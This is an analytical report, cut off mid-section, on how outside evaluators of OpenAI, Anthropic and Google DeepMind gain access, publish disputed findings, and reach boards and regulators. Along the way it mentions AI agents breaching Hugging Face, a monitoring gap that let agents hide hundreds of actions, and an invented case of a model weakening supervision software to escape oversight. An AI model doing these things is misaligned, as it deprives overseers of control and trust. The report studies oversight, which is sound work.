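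The public also has to rely on OpenAI's account of its repairs. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but METR's agreement with the company excluded the planned repairs from the investigation. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood separately reviewed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July and gave the company a full report. They published only a summary, on 22 October 2026, and had not verified the fixes that OpenAI reported.

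## Publication terms for evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's investigators made three short visits to OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack, and they could not take the transcripts with them. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works within a developer's organisation for longer, often for months, with access to its internal systems and staff. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The terms of these agreements control what an evaluator can see and what the public can read, so they largely determine how much of a disputed finding becomes public.

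Apollo Research made the technical case for the arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before public release. But a model can do harm inside the company long before then, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

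### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted embedded evaluators to have access like an employee's. According to Reuters, he also said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

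Both promises were imprecise. Access varies widely among employees of the same company, and a new engineer can't read everything the head of security can. A company could also remove the evidence for an evaluator's conclusions, leave the conclusions unchanged, and still claim that it had not exercised editorial control.

Evaluators tried to make the promises more precise in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The signatories asked for the same access as a company's "highly privileged employees", such as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. They also asked for full editorial control and the public release of findings and evidence. Under their terms, a company could redact a report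 only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessments the same month. As Reuters summarised them, developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and should disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors should control their findings, and developers should be able to protect sensitive information. The open letter's signatories would accept most of this, but they would probably object to fixing the scope in advance if that stopped an evaluator from following a problem into a part of the company the scope didn't cover.

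### Apollo's agreement with OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its four evaluators. Apollo published the main terms of its agreement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo did not give a start date, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch article.

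The team will look for "subversion". In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), this means a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
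4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining three claims. Each report will give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess. This format suits a record of disagreement because an objection has to be tied to a particular claim. METR used a similar format when it rated five of Anthropic's claims in May.

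Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. It includes relevant code and datasets, records of training runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and the ability to query models saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

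Apollo can speak only to authorised employees selected by OpenAI, although it can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that Apollo must send any follow-up about confidential information through OpenAI. These terms fall well short of the candid, direct one-on-one conversations with relevant staff that the signatories of the open letter had requested.

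OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The word "simply" makes this hard to apply, because an embarrassing finding often depends on confidential evidence, so OpenAI could have both a good and a bad reason for the same request. The terms Mowshowitz quotes do not name anyone to decide which was the real reason.

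Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. METR and Redwood Research had no such right in their monitoring review at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to the news outlet Channel NewsAsia, OpenAI could redact the public summary of their 61-page report, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Apollo's terms are also better than those METR accepted for its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

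Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Such a rule is reasonable because an engineer may misremember an event or pass on office gossip, and a published report would give the remark more authority than it deserves. An attestation also makes the company responsible for the statement, so OpenAI can't blame a confused employee if it turns out to be false. Financial auditors ask management for written representations for much the same reason, and EY resigned as Super Micro's auditor after deciding that it could no longer rely on management's.

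The drawback is that the company under assessment decides whether Apollo may publish an account from one of the company's own employees. If the company refuses, Apollo has to find other proof, which may be in records outside the agreed models and time periods.

### A disputed finding under these terms

An invented case shows how the clauses would work together. Suppose OpenAI's monitors flag 12 occasions on which a model, while tidying up code, weakened the software that supervises the company's agents. OpenAI classifies all 12 as programming mistakes. Apollo reads the model's chain of thought and concludes that in four of them the model was trying to escape supervision. Apollo therefore rejects the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

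OpenAI disputes this, arguing that the model misread its instructions and that Apollo overinterpreted an ambiguous phrase. It also asks Apollo to remove the four chain-of-thought extracts because they would show competitors how it trains its models.

An authorised engineer tells Apollo that the team saw similar cases in the spring and deleted the alerts as false alarms. OpenAI declines to attest to this, and Apollo can't prove it because the alerts are gone.

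| What happened inside OpenAI | What a reader of Apollo's report would see |
|---|---|
| Apollo identified four attempts among 12 flagged cases | The conclusion and the method |
| OpenAI had the four extracts removed | A note that evidence is missing, and how this affects the conclusion |
| An engineer described deleted alerts, and OpenAI declined to attest | A statement that OpenAI declined an attestation, and how this limits the conclusion |
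| OpenAI argued that the model had misread its instructions | As much of the argument as Apollo included and OpenAI did not redact |
| A manager decided to change nothing | Possibly nothing |

The reader would know the most important fact, that Apollo rejected the claim, and OpenAI could not remove it just because it was unwelcome. But the reader could not judge who was right about the four cases, because the dispute is about the meaning of a few sentences that only OpenAI and Apollo have read. Paraphrases might help. METR used them in its Hugging Face report when OpenAI limited the number of verbatim extracts.

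The refused attestation is harder to interpret. OpenAI might have declined because the engineer was wrong, because nobody could confirm the story after so many months, or because the story was true and damaging. Apollo's note would look the same in all three cases. It would still give a journalist, a director or a later evaluator a reason to ask about missing alerts, if Apollo could say what the refused statement was about. The quoted terms do not specify how much detail the note may include.

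If OpenAI had agreed to attest, the public record would be much stronger, because readers would learn from the company itself that it had deleted earlier alerts.

Readers would learn less if the example changed in either of two ways. If the 12 cases had involved a model outside the agreement, Apollo might have been able to list internal use of that model only as a question it couldn't assess. If OpenAI announced a repair in the fifth month, Apollo's team would already have left, and the finding would count as an unverified fix unless OpenAI invited the team back.

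### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

OpenAI plans two assessments with METR. In the first, METR will search for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring data. Within the chosen run and the agreed access, it will choose its own priorities and experiments. It had less freedom in the Hugging Face investigation, which covered only seven agreed questions.

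In the second assessment, METR would test whether OpenAI's monitors can recognise dangerous behaviour. OpenAI described the assessment as only preliminarily agreed, and Infobae reported that its scope was still under discussion. It would follow the summer's pilot review of monitoring, to which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. Among other weaknesses, they found a method agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future evaluations than they had accepted for the pilot.

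Transluce will examine whether the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training are good enough. It also plans to study, in 2027, how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study could produce findings about accepted risk, which are rarely published. If a model failed a test and OpenAI released it anyway, Transluce might be able to establish whether anyone had consciously decided to do so.

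Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Its staff will help OpenAI monitor and correct training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for the findings, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. A disagreement between Goodfire and an OpenAI team could therefore easily end as a technical discussion that nobody outside the two companies hears about.

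Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that recently discussed a takeover with OpenAI is still an awkward choice to publish criticism of OpenAI.

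Mowshowitz welcomed the four agreements because OpenAI had signed them voluntarily, but concluded they fell short of Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", with limits that differ for each evaluator. It also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of late September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz read this as a retreat from the pledge, though he hoped the pilots, which OpenAI called a first phase, would lead to wider access later.

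### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, the two were still working out what Faculty could examine and how it would report its findings. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report.

Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly. It has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Companies normally pay their own auditors, including accountants and certification bodies. The larger problem is that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The signatories of the open letter wanted evaluators to have no other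 significant business with the companies they assess. If Faculty drops a finding after Anthropic objects, outsiders may wonder whether it did so because of the evidence or the partnership, even if Faculty was right to drop it.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questioned the independence of the 12 organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, many of which he traced to the same network of donors and staff. His examples include Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser at Transluce. OpenAI has chosen both organisations, so their agreement on a finding might count for slightly less than agreement between unconnected organisations.

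In a second post on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman criticised AEF-1, the voluntary standard that the open letter cites as an example of good terms. He argued that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The second criticism describes a known problem, since METR has twice admitted that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement. Neither criticism shows that an evaluator changed a particular finding for such a reason.

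### The October dispute over editorial control

During the negotiations, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, about three weeks after the pledges. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

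The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but few people can do this work, and an evaluator who has seen several companies can more easily tell when one company's explanation is unusual.

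Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while establishing a working relationship.

Anthropic's reply therefore confirmed part of the story. A right to approve reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's words, and it applies to the evaluators with the least standing to resist it. The reply also suggests that Anthropic had given up some control over established evaluators, since it had held a veto over METR's reviews earlier in the year. For METR's September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. Reuters did not report whether Faculty counted as a new evaluator.

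OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms Apollo published in November fit this description, but those of the summer monitoring review do not, because METR and Redwood had given up the right to disclose redactions independently.

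Reuters' sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't check what either company demanded on 5 October. But Reuters had also seen a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. A person with knowledge of past dealings said this leads to arguments because the information a company considers a trade secret is often what a reader needs to judge the risk.

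### Replies, boards and governments

The contracts and principles deal mainly with an evaluator's freedom to speak. They give much less attention to the company's duty to answer.

The signatories of the open letter asked companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differed from those of other evaluators and of company employees. An evaluator could use this to publish both sides of a dispute, as internal auditors do. But the signatories did not ask developers to reply to findings in writing, so a company would not have to state its position, name the person responsible or set a date for a correction. The disclosure terms that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo's agreement do not require a reply from OpenAI either, and Reuters' summary of OpenAI's principles does not mention one.

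A duty to reply would have been a very small burden on the companies. OpenAI can write that it rejects a finding, or that it accepts the finding and will act by March, without revealing a trade secret. Without such a duty, an evaluator can publish a finding and receive no answer, as apparently happened to METR after its May review of Anthropic.

The open letter calls for evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with the company's board and other privileged oversight bodies. In the invented case, Apollo could then show the directors the four extracts that the public can't read. Apollo's quoted disclosure terms include no comparable right. But according to Infobae, OpenAI mentioned its Safety and Security Committee in connection with the assessments, so the committee may help handle the results.

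*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, treats escalation as one of seven design questions. It recommends clear escalation mechanisms, continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo's two reports in four months come close to that pace, but only for one term.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report publicly on the results. It warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if their findings had little influence on development decisions. A published rejection of a claim puts some pressure on a company, particularly if the company had relied on that claim to continue training a model. But that pressure depends on someone outside the company noticing the rejection.

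The open letter contains no provision for warning a government. Its phrase "other privileged oversight bodies" might cover a regulator, but could equally mean a committee inside the company. Apollo's quoted terms and Reuters' summary of OpenAI's principles do not mention such warnings either. A government could read the public report, but only after OpenAI had redacted it. That might be soon enough if an evaluator had found a weak argument about training, but it would be too late if the evaluator had discovered that a company's agents were attacking someone else's computers and the company refused to stop them.

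### The dismissal of three OpenAI employees

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni said he had also helped investigate it. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's reporting, both men linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators.

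Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever doing so. Wang said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

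OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote in a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three fired researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. They said an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside group. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier Wall Street Journal report that the allegation was about sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. METR declined to comment to NPR.

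OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the employees say it never gave them the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. The two accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI could have believed that Korbak shared too much with METR while Korbak believed he was doing the job the company had given him. A written list of what he was allowed to share would have helped settle the question.

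In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and preserve open discussion between those researchers and its safety staff. They warned that the dismissals were already discouraging former colleagues from speaking. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors, which it announced five weeks later.

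The open letter's protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them, even though evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records to request. Apollo's agreement gives some protection to staff on OpenAI's authorised list, because OpenAI can't easily object to a conversation it approved. They may still speak cautiously, knowing that OpenAI will see any statement Apollo wants it to attest. An employee who knows about the deleted alerts but isn't on the list can't discuss them with Apollo under the agreement, so Apollo may never know to ask for an attestation.

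## Who inside an AI company answers for a refused finding

An evaluator's contract controls what the evaluator may publish, but what the company does with an unwelcome finding depends mostly on its safety framework. In this document, a developer explains how it will judge and limit the most serious risks from its models. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Companies write their own frameworks and can revise them.

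### Who decides at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic drafts a risk report that relies on monitoring software to catch AI agents copying passwords. An outside expert tells the company that the software misses a quarter of attempts.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, describes how the company reviews the draft. Employees first comment on weaknesses in its methods and evidence, and Anthropic "usually" asks trusted outsiders for feedback too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then receive the draft with all the internal feedback and any available external feedback. Together they decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead.

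The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy, approves decisions about models, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and handles reports that the company has broken it. An objection to the monitoring software may therefore go to someone who has already relied on that software to approve a model.

The officer and the chief executive may reject the objection, and the policy doesn't require them to give the expert reasons in writing. They must publish their reasoning about each major risk and explain why they think the benefits justify it, but they could do this without mentioning the missed attempts.

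After approving the report, they must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal feedback. Anthropic set up the Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of the company's directors. External feedback does not have to be sent to either body. The directors would automatically see an employee's complaint about the monitoring software, but they might never see the same complaint from an outsider unless someone forwarded it or they asked.

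The board and the Trust must approve a risk report only if Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose. Anthropic would need their approval if it accepted the finding that its monitoring was weak and defended the release because other companies' monitoring was just as weak. If it disputed the finding and kept calling the risk low, it would only have to inform them. Anthropic therefore needs less approval to deny a problem than to admit it and release the model anyway. Internal auditors, by contrast, can go to the board when a manager accepts excessive risk, whatever argument the manager uses.

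### When Anthropic must have an outside review

Formal external review has separate rules. Anthropic must complete one whenever a risk report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model.

A report is significantly redacted if someone who reads only the public version can't meaningfully judge whether Anthropic is right about the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report meets this definition, so management can't avoid a review by calling the missing passages unimportant. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review of all or part of any risk report, for any reason.

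Anthropic alone decides whether a model is highly capable, by judging whether it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely.

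In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an SEC filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

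Zinner points out that both statements can be true. It is still unclear whether Anthropic must have its next risk report reviewed. The rule applies to reports that cover a highly capable model, and Anthropic could say that none of its current models qualifies. Yet Anthropic promises risk reports "subject to external review" in the same policy's list of what it will do at this threshold, with no condition about redactions. A footnote describes the list as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, so a lawyer could argue either way. METR's opinion about the July models wouldn't settle the question, because whether the rule applies depends on Anthropic's own conclusion.

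### What the reviewer sees and publishes

Anthropic selects the reviewer, but it must consult the board and get the Trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic wants reviewers with reasons to be candid. It rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on AI companies like itself, so an organisation that earned half its income from AI developers could still qualify.

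The reviewer receives a nearly complete report. Anthropic can remove only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It may also divide the report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. Dividing it makes sense because the report covers both biological weapons and AI sabotage, but reviewers can miss a weakness if one reviewer's section relies on safeguards described in another's.

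The policy gives the reviewer access to the report, but it doesn't promise any models to test, raw data or interviews. A reviewer could read that the monitoring software works well and have no right to try it. Anthropic only "expects" to spend some time on follow-up questions.

The timetable makes it hard for a review to affect the decision. Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report on 1 March and send it to the board that day. The reviewer must receive it by 8 March, and Anthropic will ask for the reviewer's public comments within 30 days, by 7 April. By then the two executives will have been committed to their conclusion for more than five weeks. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing reviews before the board and Trust consider the report, and may require this later.

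The reviewer must address whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where the reviewer disagrees and why, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. The reviewer also assesses the redactions, including whether any of them matter to a disagreement, so outsiders can tell when a dispute depends on evidence they can't read.

Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic handled the review. These terms are better than those METR had in the spring, when Anthropic could veto its reviews. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. One large exception to publication is that a review requested by the Trust may be private.

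### Anthropic's duty to reply

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to answer a reviewer. Each new risk report must discuss changes to safety practices since the previous report, some earlier decisions to use models internally, and missed safety goals. It doesn't have to discuss open findings, so Anthropic could leave them out of every report.

Anthropic's reply in November came from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He responded publicly on the day METR's work came out. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also admitted, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive and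 could help others go faster.

In this reply, a named senior person took a position and gave reasons, which is some of what an auditor would want from management. But it was a social media post that did not respond to each finding, and the policy does not require McCandlish or anyone else to write another.

Anthropic has stricter rules for complaints from its own staff. If an employee reports a possible breach of the policy, the company must investigate promptly and document both the report and the results. The board receives a quarterly update that includes complaints the company considers unfounded. A report about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a director. These rules apply to an outsider's finding only if an employee turns it into a complaint about a breach of the policy, and rejecting a sound finding for poor reasons might not be a breach.

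About once a year, Anthropic also hires a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. That reviewer could discover that the company skipped a required external review, but its scope does not include judging whether the company was right to reject an external review's result.

The Trust's one regular opportunity to speak in public is the commentary that closes Anthropic's new annual *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees could use it to describe a finding that management had refused, but the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require them to.

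### Who decides at OpenAI

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints, can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Leadership also decides whether to accept any remaining risk.

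An outside finding would normally reach the Safety Advisory Group as evidence. The group doesn't have to ask independent experts for their opinions, but if it does, it must consider the answers it gets. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. If the group dismissed the finding about monitoring software, there should be an internal record of why, but the framework doesn't entitle the evaluator to see it.

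Publication is up to the company, which is why OpenAI could explain its refusals for gpt-oss and leave out a similar entry for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally has more power than Anthropic's policy gives its board or the Trust. The committee can demand reports from leadership, and OpenAI's board can reverse leadership's decisions. Under terms that OpenAI accepted from Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, the committee can also require additional safeguards or stop a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. An evaluator who persuaded the committee would have a real chance of changing the outcome.

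Getting a refused finding to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can be difficult. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in 2024, it announced that company leadership would brief the members on safety tests for major releases, so the people who rejected a finding could be the ones who explain it to the committee.

These arrangements may soon change. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026, when it published a separate framework on how its practices fit new laws, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August, after the Hugging Face attack, the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI could use the rewrite to let evaluators report directly to the committee.

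### Who decides at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific about who is responsible. It centers on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In the February 2025 version, Google listed three internal councils that might review and approve its plan when a model approached such a level. One of them, the AGI Safety Council, would also periodically check how the company was applying the framework.

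The September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, before Google releases a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. Google also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The company's own governance bodies decide whether the argument is good enough.

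An outside evaluator who thought the safety case was wrong would have no defined way to appeal to those bodies. Google doesn't commit in the framework to answering objections in writing or to informing the directors of Alphabet, its parent company. It does aim to tell government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious risk to public safety that Google hasn't dealt with. But Google decides when that has happened, so this is little help to an evaluator who thinks Google has underestimated the risk.

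### How outsiders scored the frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, has tried to measure these differences. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. They grouped the criteria under risk identification, analysis, reduction and governance. The governance criteria include whether a company has independent internal auditors, uses external ones, and has a board committee that oversees risk.

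The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another but would still fall well short of the researchers' standard. In ratings SaferAI released in July 2025, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%.

These are overall scores, so a company could raise its total by defining its risk limits better without giving auditors more influence. The researchers scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. Anthropic's score is out of date because the company rewrote its policy in February 2026 and added most of its external review rules after SaferAI's assessment.

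### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
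3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

The last of these could help with refused findings. The committee will "oversee and receive reports from" the external auditors as well as the internal teams, according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An evaluator at Google would then have a route to directors that Google's own framework doesn't provide. At Anthropic, the committee would receive the external feedback that management doesn't currently have to pass on.

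The committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated". Read literally, this doesn't allow a company to accept a risk or dispute a finding. In practice, a company could argue that a disputed finding isn't an "issue" until someone with authority agrees that it is, and the signatories didn't say who has that authority.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. For now, a company can choose its own auditor, and the quoted clauses set no deadline for repairs and don't require anyone to explain a refusal in writing or publish anything. They also don't provide for a warning to the government if the committee sides with management. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, so they may later agree on some of these details.

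*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the accord as advocating steps similar to Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. The similarity is limited, because his proposal included access like an employee's, while the accord's clause on external auditors doesn't specify any level of access. The accord is also voluntary. A company that ignored its auditor would break a public promise to the president, which might be embarrassing, but the auditor couldn't enforce that promise.

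### Can a board overrule its managers?

Sending refused findings to the board may achieve little if directors know only what managers tell them. Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in a 2024 interview that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it almost impossible for them to know how well those processes worked. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that a review by an outside law firm had concluded that the board did not dismiss Altman over product safety concerns. His reply doesn't settle whether the directors had been well informed.

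Direct reports from an auditor would reduce this dependence but not remove it, because directors would still ask the company's own experts whether a technical objection is right. Those experts know the systems best and may have built them. A committee with its own technical advisers could question both sides more effectively.

Another argument for leaving findings with managers is that only they can fix the problem. Directors can't rewrite monitoring software and may meet only a few times a year. When OpenAI's staff looked into the alert of 27 June, before the Hugging Face attack, it would have made no sense to wait for a committee to decide whether to stop the test.

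But the staff advised against stopping it. The people best placed to act quickly can also misjudge the danger, and if a finding goes no further than them, nobody else can challenge their decision. Speed matters for the first decision, but much less for deciding whether a refusal should stand for the next six months.

A finding should go to a manager who can order the repair and to the board committee at the same time. The manager would answer in writing by a fixed date, and the committee would read the auditor's own text when reviewing any refusal. Anthropic would need few new procedures for this, because it could handle findings from its outside reviewers the way it already handles complaints from its employees.

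## What American audit laws require when developer and auditor disagree

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework, and no auditor can enforce the White House Accord. Under Illinois and California law, a developer can also reject an auditor's finding without answering it in writing. Illinois made outside audits compulsory through SB 315, which its legislature passed (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026) and Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. California adopted two laws on AI auditors in September, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

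### Who faces an audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires yearly audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin in 2028. If a company qualifies later, its audit duty starts 90 days after it qualifies.

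The auditor checks whether the developer complies with one section of the Act, which requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of its risk assessments for internal use of its models. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

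An auditor could therefore give a developer a clean report without deciding whether its models are safe. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey would be hard to raise in such an audit. The auditor would have to argue that the company's "very low" risk rating was materially false or misleading, and the Act excuses good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

A compliance audit gives the auditor written criteria, which METR mostly lacked. If the developer commits in its framework to a test before every release, the auditor can check whether the test was run. But the developer writes the framework, and few actions would violate a vague promise. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. After an unwelcome finding, it could therefore weaken the promise it had broken. That wouldn't erase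 the earlier breach, but the next year's auditor would apply the new wording.

### What the auditor reads and writes

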